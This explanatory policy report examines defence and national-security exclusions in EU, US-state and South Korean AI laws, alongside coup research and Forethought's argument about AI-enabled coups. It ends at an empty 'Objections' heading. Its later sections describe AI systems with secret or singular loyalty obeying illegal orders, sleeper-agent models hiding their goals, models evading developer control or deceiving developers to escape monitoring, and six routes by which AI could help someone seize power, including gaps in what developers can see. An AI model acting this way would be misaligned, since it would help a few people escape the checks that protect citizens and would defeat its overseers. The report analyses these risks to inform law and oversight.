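# Military and national-security exclusions in AI laws, and the risk of AI-enabled coups

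## What do AI laws require of developers, and what is an AI-enabled coup?

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have laws that require developers of advanced artificial intelligence to assess and reduce its risks. None of these laws covers everything a government does with AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the state laws do not count lawful federal government activity among the risks that developers must manage. An exclusion is a clause like these, which removes a purpose, body or activity from a law's scope or its definition of risk. Defence exclusions are common, but these matter more than most because people who overthrow governments tend to command soldiers or police, and some researchers argue that AI could let them do it with far fewer willing helpers.

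### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and the same company can have duties under both. An AI model is the trained component, in practice a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. An AI system is the product a person operates, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it contains a model.

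For AI systems, the two main roles are provider and deployer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them simply as developers and users. A company that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and a bank that uses it to assess customers is a deployer. Importers and distributors also have duties.

A developer's duties under the EU AI Act depend on what the system is for. The Act bans some practices and requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A provider of such a system must keep technical documentation, run a risk-management process, pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and monitor the system once it is on the market. Uuk (2026), in *The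 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that certain deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to a national authority.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

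The rules on models are further along. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many systems by other companies. Every provider of such a model must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the European Commission's list of these risks, which includes incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, models that escape human control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

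These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could do little about a provider that ignored them. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office exercises this power over model providers, and it can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office also oversees systems that a provider builds on its own model.

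The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluation of models and how developers monitor their use after release. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk. The Commission can therefore already ask a model developer, under threat of a fine, how it monitors customers' use of its models. It is harder to say whether the answer must cover military customers.

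### The frontier laws

The American laws focus much more on the company than on what its product is for. California passed the first, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing and a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). New York passed its RAISE Act and then rewrote it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's text. The rewrite cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are the frontier laws.

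All three laws apply to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of the demanding duties fall on the few companies that qualify as "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

What those companies must look for depends on one defined term, catastrophic risk, and the three statutes define it in nearly identical words. The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses of more than one billion dollars. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing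 at least one of these things:

1. giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a harm only if both its scale and the kind of conduct that caused it qualify. If a model, acting unsupervised, stole twenty million dollars in each of a hundred unrelated incidents, the definition would not cover the two billion dollars in losses, because no single incident would pass the threshold. It would also not cover a model that gave a human attacker excellent advice on conventional explosives, however many people died, because conventional weapons are not on the list and a human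 was in charge of the attack.

The laws impose similar duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds if they have, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must then keep the full version for five years.

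Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

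The laws differ mainly in timing and in how much the state verifies developers' claims. The table draws on California's statute, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
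|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028; the law itself takes effect a year earlier |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
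| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, developers have only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest difference among the states is that Illinois requires an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer to see the unredacted documents and judge whether the company has substantially complied. California and New York depend much more on what the developer chooses to write down, although a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation.

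### Coups, self-coups and entrenchment

People can take or keep power illegitimately in several ways, and the differences affect which law might catch them.

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. On 11 September 1973, for example, Chile's armed forces bombed the presidential palace, overthrew President Salvador Allende and installed a military junta.

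In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally takes powers that belong to other institutions or stays in office past the legal limit. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru took such powers on 5 April 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support.

Entrenchment is a slower process in which those in office weaken elections, courts, media or the opposition until nobody can remove them. Many of the steps look lawful at the time. In Venezuela, the governing majority under Hugo Chávez enlarged the supreme court from 20 to 32 judges in 2004 and filled it with allies. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, that court stripped an opposition-controlled legislature of most of its power. It is hard to say exactly when Venezuelans lost the ability to vote their government out, and a law that covers only discrete incidents or plainly illegal acts will be hard to apply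 to such a gradual process.

"Seizure of power" covers all of these.

An AI-enabled coup is a coup or self-coup in which AI systems supply the force, labour or planning that would otherwise require many willing people. *AI-enabled coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely to attempt one. Including company leaders stretches the word "coup" a little, since a chief executive is not a state insider, but Forethought means cases in which such a person gains control of the state's own forces, for example by hacking into military robots the state has already deployed.

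Forethought names three conditions that would raise the risk of an AI-enabled coup. AI systems might have a singular loyalty, openly obeying one leader instead of the law or an institution. Someone might give them a secret loyalty during development, so that they covertly serve a particular person or group. Or a few people might have exclusive access to capabilities such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence. In each case, a plotter would have to persuade fewer officers and officials.

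Forethought's argument concerns future AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. Nobody is known to have staged a coup with such a system. The closest thing to experimental evidence that Forethought cites is the demonstration of "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. This makes secret loyalty technically plausible, but it is weak evidence of how likely anyone is to build it into a weapon or get away with it.

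AI could also help a government entrench itself through surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Forethought thinks this might lead to what it calls an executive coup, roughly a self-coup. The boundary between entrenchment and an executive coup is therefore blurry, and a government could cross it without buying new technology.

### Two kinds of exclusion

The exclusions in these laws work in different ways, and New York's RAISE Act contains two kinds. The first exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, so they do not have to write a framework or report incidents for that research. The second excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that sells to the federal government is still fully subject to the Act and must publish its framework, report incidents and tell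 the truth about both, but it has no duty to look for dangers that come from what its government customer lawfully does.

Like the university clause, the AI Act's military exclusion removes a use from scope. If a company builds a targeting system solely for a defence ministry, the Act's rules on AI systems do not apply to the system, whatever the risk. The federal-government clauses in California and Illinois work like New York's.

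Where a remedy might lie depends on this distinction. When a law excludes a use from its scope, a duty can still affect that use indirectly if it applies to something else, such as the general-purpose model inside the military system. A law that leaves a risk out of its central definition still covers the developer, but almost every duty based on that definition omits the risk, including the framework, the risk assessments and the Illinois audit. An auditor can thoroughly check that a company has complied with the statute without ever examining the omitted risk.

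Military and national-security exclusions concern the institutions that a coup or self-coup would most obviously need. Mandatory risk management may still cover the likely routes to a seizure of power, through the developer or in some other way. If it doesn't, that protection has to come from military law, contracts and new legislation.

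## Do seizures of power usually run through armed forces and security services?

The concern about military exclusions is based on the assumption that people who seize power generally do so through soldiers, police or intelligence agencies. Coup data support this assumption, though partly because of how researchers define a coup. Data on self-coups are more limited, and leaders who entrench themselves in power mostly do so by other means.

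### Counting coups

Most researchers use the list of coups that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled. Their 2011 paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counts only illegal, overt attempts by state insiders to unseat the sitting executive, whether or not anyone dies.

The definition excludes a revolt by Nepalese police over their food rations, which was a mutiny because the police did not challenge the prime minister. It excludes the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because the main actors were foreign. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots that never became visible attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression.

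Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne concede that seven days is somewhat arbitrary. But judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require knowing the plotters' motives, and coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy.

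Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that a later version of Powell and Thyne's list, which runs to 2017, has 475 attempts and 235 successes. The success rate has therefore stayed close to half. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned of substantial revisions to come.

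The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center has a much longer list, with 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Much of the difference arises because the project counts conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne reject, and also takeovers by rebels and other groups outside the state.

The lists are much closer on successful coups by soldiers. Albrecht and colleagues reported 227 in an earlier Cline list covering 1946 to 2005. Powell and Thyne reported 235, although their figure includes coups by civilians and covers a different period.

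Powell and Thyne count only coups by state insiders, so soldiers unsurprisingly dominate their list. They excluded 153 cases of rebel or insurgent fighting and 43 popular protests when they checked earlier datasets. But their definition includes coups by civilian ministers and officials, so the number led by soldiers is still informative.

Active soldiers lead nearly all coups. *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023) presents a dataset, built with Bastian Herre, that identifies the leaders of 452 coups between 1950 and 2020. Senior officers led 46 per cent, mid-ranking officers 33 per cent and junior officers 14 per cent. Only 8 per cent had no active soldier among their leaders.

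Even civilian plotters usually need soldiers to support them or stand aside. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the army.

### Why officers join a coup

Most soldiers know nothing about a coup until it has begun. Then they have to choose a side quickly, with little information, and may face prison or execution if that side loses. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that this makes a coup a coordination problem, in which officers care about who should govern but also want to be on the same side as the rest of the army.

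Singh models this with a standard example from game theory, in which two people want to spend an evening together but disagree about where to go. Each would rather go to the other's choice than go out alone.

Suppose, for example, that an officer opposes a coup and, to use invented numbers, values a united army that stays loyal at 2, a united army that backs the coup at 1, and a split army at 0. If he thinks the others will join with probability *p*, then joining is worth *p* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*). He does better by joining whenever *p* is above two-thirds, even though he wants the coup to fail. For an officer who favours the coup, the first two values are reversed and the threshold falls to one-third.

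Plotters can therefore win over officers who dislike them by making success look certain. This helps explain why they often try to capture radio and television stations early. According to War on the Rocks' summary of Singh's advice, their broadcasts should spend little time on the justice of the cause and insist that the plotters have already won, which becomes true if enough officers believe it. The theory also helps explain why few coups involve much fighting, since officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

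Singh divides coups into those led by generals, those led by majors and colonels (who command the fighting units), and those led by captains, lower-ranking officers and enlisted men. He expects the chance of success to rise with the leaders' rank, because generals have the connections and authority to convince other officers that a coup has succeeded before it has.

Later datasets support this. Albrecht and colleagues found that senior officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, while all other officers succeeded in 29 per cent. They count an attempt as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, which is slightly stricter than Powell and Thyne's measure. They group officers by political position as well as rank, so a general outside the political elite falls among the other officers. Eschenauer-Engler, who groups plotters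 by rank alone, reports success in about 36 per cent of coups by mid-ranking and junior officers and a higher rate for senior officers.

These rates do not prove Singh's explanation. A review in Australian Outlook points out that higher-ranking officers may succeed because they command more force. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz cites two failed coups as further problems for the explanation. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a major newspaper. In Ghana in 1967, where loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging, plotters controlled the message until loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

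Capozza's *When Coups Win* also treats coups as a coordination problem, but cautions against reading too much into success rates. Plotters act when they think their chances justify the risk of execution. A success rate near half may therefore reflect how much risk plotters will accept, and be poor evidence of how easily a government would fall. Capozza also argues that those with the least firepower succeed most often, which is hard to reconcile with the view that generals win through superior force.

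Whether loyalty or expectations matter more, a coup can fail because too many officers refuse to join it. AI that did the work of some of those officers could weaken this check.

### Self-coups

Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups because the person who seizes power is already the chief executive, and they removed 52 of them from earlier datasets. The real number is probably higher, since researchers compiled those datasets to record coups and included self-coups more or less by accident. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* introduces a dataset of self-coups from 1945 to 2024 and argues that researchers have often overlooked the effect of self-coups on democratic decline.

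A president trying to seize power has several advantages over a rebellious colonel. He can give orders through the normal chain of command, he may have appointed the generals who receive them, and he can claim emergency powers. Many soldiers will not know whether his orders are legal. He may also need only a small force to close a parliament and detain a few opponents.

A president who tries to shut down the legislature or the courts still needs people to enforce the order. When President Kais Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in July 2021, soldiers blocked its gates and turned the speaker away. President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala tried to dissolve Congress and the highest courts in May 1993. The army went along with him at first but then withdrew its support, and he was out of office within about a week of the attempt.

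### Entrenchment mostly uses courts, media rules and election law

Coups have become less common since the 1960s, and democracies now decline in other ways. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argues that classic coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while what she calls executive aggrandisement has become more common. In executive aggrandisement, elected leaders weaken the institutions that constrain them one at a time, usually through a parliamentary vote, a referendum or a court ruling.

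In *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019), Lührmann and Lindberg attribute about 70 per cent of cases in the current wave of democratic decline to leaders who came to power legally and then gradually undermined democratic norms without abolishing the main institutions.

A government can concentrate power without needing soldiers or police raids, as Hungary's did after Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. Fidesz created a media regulator and used its majority to choose the members. It also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced many senior judges out at once, and redrew the electoral map.

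The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Gothenburg that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions, found a similar pattern more widely. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counts 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2024, and reports that freedom of expression was deteriorating in 44 countries. Governments most often censored the media, and they also undermined elections and civil society.

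These findings rely heavily on expert judgement. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy in recent years. They suggest the experts may have become more pessimistic. This seriously challenges claims about how much democracy has declined, but it casts less doubt on accounts of the methods that governments such as Hungary's used.

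Security services can help those in power entrench themselves long before anyone uses force. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus, spyware that gives its operator access to a phone's contents. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Pegasus had infected Krzysztof Brejza's phone dozens of times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. This kind of surveillance needs a few willing officials, and the public may not hear of it until after the election.

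The armed forces become more important when there are mass protests. Eschenauer-Engler argues that a mass uprising can bring down an autocratic government unless the military is willing to suppress it. China's army did so in 1989 and Syria's in 2011, while the armed forces of East Germany in 1989 and Tunisia in 2011 did not save their governments. In Venezuela, judges did much to entrench the government, but it still needed armed force to defend its position. After the supreme court moved against the opposition-controlled legislature, the National Guard helped put down months of protests in 2017, during which more than a hundred people died.

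### South Korea, 3 December 2024

The South Korean case shows in unusual detail how a self-coup can depend on people at several levels obeying orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television, accusing his opponents of anti-state activity. A decree in the name of the army chief banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

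South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency, but requires the president to lift it if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly has 300 members, so the opposition needed 151 votes, and the attempt depended heavily on whether enough lawmakers could get into the chamber.

The Constitutional Court later set out what Yoon and his defence minister had ordered:

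- Troops were to enter the Assembly, and commanders were to break down doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers could assemble to vote.
- The national police chief learned of the decree's contents from the martial-law commander, and Yoon telephoned him several times. The police then closed the Assembly's gates.
- The military's counterintelligence command was to locate 14 people, including the speaker and party leaders, so that it could arrest them if necessary. Yoon told a deputy head of the civilian intelligence service to help.
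- Soldiers were to enter the National Election Commission and inspect its computer systems.

Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers and said he had meant only to warn the opposition. The court rejected this account.

Prosecutors put the force at about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police, but many of them were slow to act or did less than their commanders wanted. Officers responsible for Seoul's restricted airspace delayed the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell them the purpose of the flight. The helicopters landed shortly before midnight, more than an hour after Yoon's speech. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he received an order to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly building, and that he told the troops following him not to cross the bridge leading to it.

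The police let some lawmakers through before sealing the gates again, and others climbed the fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at soldiers who came in through broken windows. The soldiers carried rifles but did not fire on anyone. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

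When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. Singh's theory fits part of this. Politicians broadcast live on their way into the Assembly and crowds gathered outside, so officers watching had good reason to doubt that the attempt would succeed. But some officers also seem to have thought the orders were wrong, whatever others did.

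Yoon's attempt was a self-coup, so it does not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. But it depended on the same institutions a coup would have, as well as the police and civilian intelligence. People at several points in the chain of command did their jobs slowly or badly, which was enough to stop him without a mutiny.

### South Korea's AI law

On 26 December 2024, just over three weeks after Yoon declared martial law, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Lawmakers had started work on the bill well before the declaration, so it was not a response to Yoon's attempt. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires safety measures for very large AI models and adds duties for "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medical care, hiring and lending.

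Article 4 excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, where a presidential decree specifies it. A commercial model that the army also uses has other purposes, so on a plain reading the exclusion would not cover the model itself. A system built only for the counterintelligence command could fall entirely outside the Act if the decree covers it.

The decree matters because the government issues it without a vote in the Assembly. The executive can therefore help decide, within the Act's limits, which of its own military and intelligence systems the law covers. In a self-coup, the law would need to restrain the head of that executive.

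The Act's list of high-impact AI includes the analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations and arrests, so police use of AI is not excluded as such. A police system might still be exempt if it is used only for national security and the decree covers it.

There is no sign that AI played a significant part in Yoon's attempt, and the Act would not have stopped him from giving orders to human soldiers. Its military and national-security exclusion would matter in a future attempt where AI systems did some of the work that his soldiers, police and intelligence officers did reluctantly or refused to do.

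### How far the premise holds

Soldiers lead almost all coups, and the rest usually need soldiers to cooperate or at least not intervene. An AI law that excludes military systems therefore leaves out the AI used by the institution that matters most in a coup, although plotters could also use civilian AI to plan one or spread propaganda.

Self-coups usually run through armed forces and security services, if those include the police and intelligence agencies. A president may need only a few units to obey for a few hours, and may be able to close parliament with police while keeping the army in reserve. An AI law that excluded the armed forces but covered the police would still apply to some of the forces a president might use.

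The premise that seizures of power usually run through armed forces and security services is weakest when a government already in power entrenches itself. A government that controls the courts and the media regulator may not need force until it faces mass protests or loses an election it refuses to accept. Before then, the AI systems it uses are more likely to belong to civilian ministries, regulators, police or friendly media companies, so removing the military exclusions from AI laws would do little about these earlier stages.

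## What would AI change about the need for soldiers and officials?

President Yoon's self-coup failed partly because he depended on soldiers and police who could work slowly or refuse to help. "AI-Enabled Coups", an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence.

### The argument

Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and a working economy to pay for them. Any of these people may refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, one of Forethought's examples, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

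AI would weaken this check if it could do these people's jobs. Forethought considers systems that outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. A company could run many copies of such a system, each working all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many hours as the average American worker works.

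Forethought estimates that by 2030 one company's systems might do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. The range is wide because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. The low end is about a quarter of the number of people who now work in research and development worldwide, and the high end is several times the human population.

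A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems, and decided whom those systems obeyed, would no longer need to win people over. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work. The leader could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power.

The leader would not need to replace everyone. In an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of military AI systems being loyal to the plotters might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. This fits Naunihal Singh's theory that officers join the side they expect to win. Plotters would not have to persuade an automated unit, and seeing it guard parliament might convince human officers that the coup had succeeded. But the plan would fail if enough of the other 90 per cent resisted.

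The argument also depends on AI systems obeying the leader's illegal orders. AI that reliably refused such orders could be a stronger check than a human officer, who may go along with a coup for fear of ending up on the losing side. Forethought accepts that AI will not be blindly loyal by default, and expects people to press for systems that follow the law. Whether automation makes coups easier therefore depends on who decides how the systems respond to orders.

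### Singular loyalty

A head of state or senior commander could make AI systems loyal to himself when the government buys them and sets their rules. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

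Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed the president might be legal in the United States. He believes the Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but he is not confident that its text would forbid such an army.

Good rules for these systems are hard to write even when everyone means well. A president and a parliament may disagree about whether an emergency decree is valid, and a machine may have to act before a court can decide. The machine may also have less information than a human would, and people can give it false information. Software that checked only for a valid authorisation might have immediately cleared the helicopters that officers in Seoul delayed.

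### Secret loyalty

Someone would have to introduce a secret loyalty during development, before the customer received the system. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely culprits, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign spy might also do it. A simple backdoor makes a model misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would be more dangerous because it would pursue someone's interests flexibly, including in situations nobody had planned for.

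In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed. Researchers could train models to deceive users, but this took a lot of technical work, and the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects this to become easier if companies automate their own AI research. Fewer employees would then see how their company builds its models, and secretly loyal systems could train the same loyalty into their successors.

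A company leader who built a secret loyalty into a model would risk exposure for years because, as Davidson points out, a better test might reveal the loyalty in a saved copy long after the model's release. A president who openly demands obedient systems has no secret to keep, so singular loyalty looks like the easier option for someone who already runs a government.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access arises after training, when a developer or government decides who may use a model. Company leaders have it by default before they release a new system. Officials could gain it by bringing AI development under government control, or by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a few people on security grounds.

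When Filan asked whether exclusive access would be enough for a self-coup, Davidson was much less sure than he was about singular loyalty. He thought a leader would most obviously use that access to get advice on putting loyal AI into the government and armed forces. The alternative, building new weapons quickly in automated factories, relies on much more speculative claims about what AI could do.

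*mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and discusses the danger of someone hacking autonomous weapons. Such hacking could enable a coup only if armed forces had already deployed many of these weapons. Restricting a model with strong hacking abilities keeps it away from criminals, but also leaves fewer outsiders able to match or check the people who have it.

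### Six routes to a seizure of power

Forethought mostly groups its scenarios by technique, such as hacking or secret loyalty. Grouping them by which institution uses the AI, and for what, is more useful for testing whether a law would help, because exclusions often depend on those two facts. Forethought's scenarios, together with what coup leaders and presidents have needed in the past, suggest six routes.

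It also matters whether the developer can see how its model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually record requests, but it may see nothing once a customer runs the model on a closed network. EdgeRunner AI, for example, develops military models that work without an internet connection, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

1. Automated forces. Armed drones and robots do the work of soldiers in a coup or self-coup. A head of state or senior commander would usually control them. The developer of the underlying model would probably not see their orders, because contractors would build the control systems and the armed forces would operate them. Forethought also imagines a company leader secretly building a private force, in which case the developer's own leadership would control the AI.

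2. Surveillance of opponents by intelligence agencies. AI reads intercepted messages and tracks politicians, judges and journalists, work that would otherwise take many analysts. The agency controls the system, and secrecy would usually prevent the developer from seeing how the agency used it. Even with access, the developer might not know whether the person under surveillance was a spy or an opposition leader.

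3. Policing and detention. AI identifies protesters, looks for grounds to prosecute them and recommends whom to detain. Police chiefs and interior ministers control it. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, so cheap AI labour could help a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. A developer might see some of this if police used its online service, but less if they bought a product that another company had built on its model.

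4. Cyber operations against state institutions. Someone uses AI to disrupt a parliament, court or electoral commission, or breaks into military communications to make a coup look certain to succeed. The person in control might be an official, an officer or a company executive with access to an unusually capable model. A developer that hosted the model could see the activity, though it might look like legitimate security testing. If the developer's own chief executive were responsible, employees would need the power to inspect what he was doing.

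5. Automation of the civil service. A leader replaces officials with AI systems that carry out instructions without objecting, perhaps even in bodies that should restrain him, such as electoral commissions. The executive controls the systems. The developer would probably know about such a large contract and might see individual requests, but many would look like routine administration.

6. A secret loyalty inserted before delivery. The government believes it controls the system, which actually serves whoever arranged the loyalty. The decisive step happens inside the developer, so its employees and auditors have the best chance of discovering it. The customer may see nothing unusual until the system acts.

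A developer that keeps full records may still not recognise an attempt to seize power. Forethought warns that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, and that some resembles legal activities such as lobbying. Propaganda and political advice could support any of the six routes, and a leader could get both from ordinary commercial AI.

### How the US military uses frontier models

The US defence department has given much of its workforce access to commercial AI. Its portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal already offered Google's Gemini when it added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

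Much of the publicly described military use of AI is office work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives several examples from November 2026. A Pentagon team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build a tool that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut the time to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, and a chatbot helps army recruiters work out which waivers an applicant needs. The head of the team that built the tools provided the time-saving figures, and MeriTalk mentions no independent check.

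The department is also putting models on secret networks. It signed agreements with eight companies in May, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The agreements alone do not show what the models do there. But the Pentagon team that built the cyber tool also works on Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify targets, so frontier models may do more than paperwork.

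Even a chatbot can affect military operations. According to The Western Journal, a conservative outlet citing the defence department, an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear-weapons components, and US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that an analyst seemed to have used a chatbot to help write the report.

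Meanwhile, the department is investing heavily in weapons that need fewer people. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The department wants $54.6 billion for its Defence Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the previous $226 million (The National, *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones*, 2026), although a budget request does not show how much independence the weapons will have.

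Current military use of AI is still a long way from an army of robots that obeys one person. An officer who writes reports faster with a chatbot can still refuse an illegal order. AI is closer to replacing people in surveillance and administration, because current models can already read and summarise large amounts of text. A government could therefore need fewer analysts and clerks well before it could do without soldiers.

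### Objections

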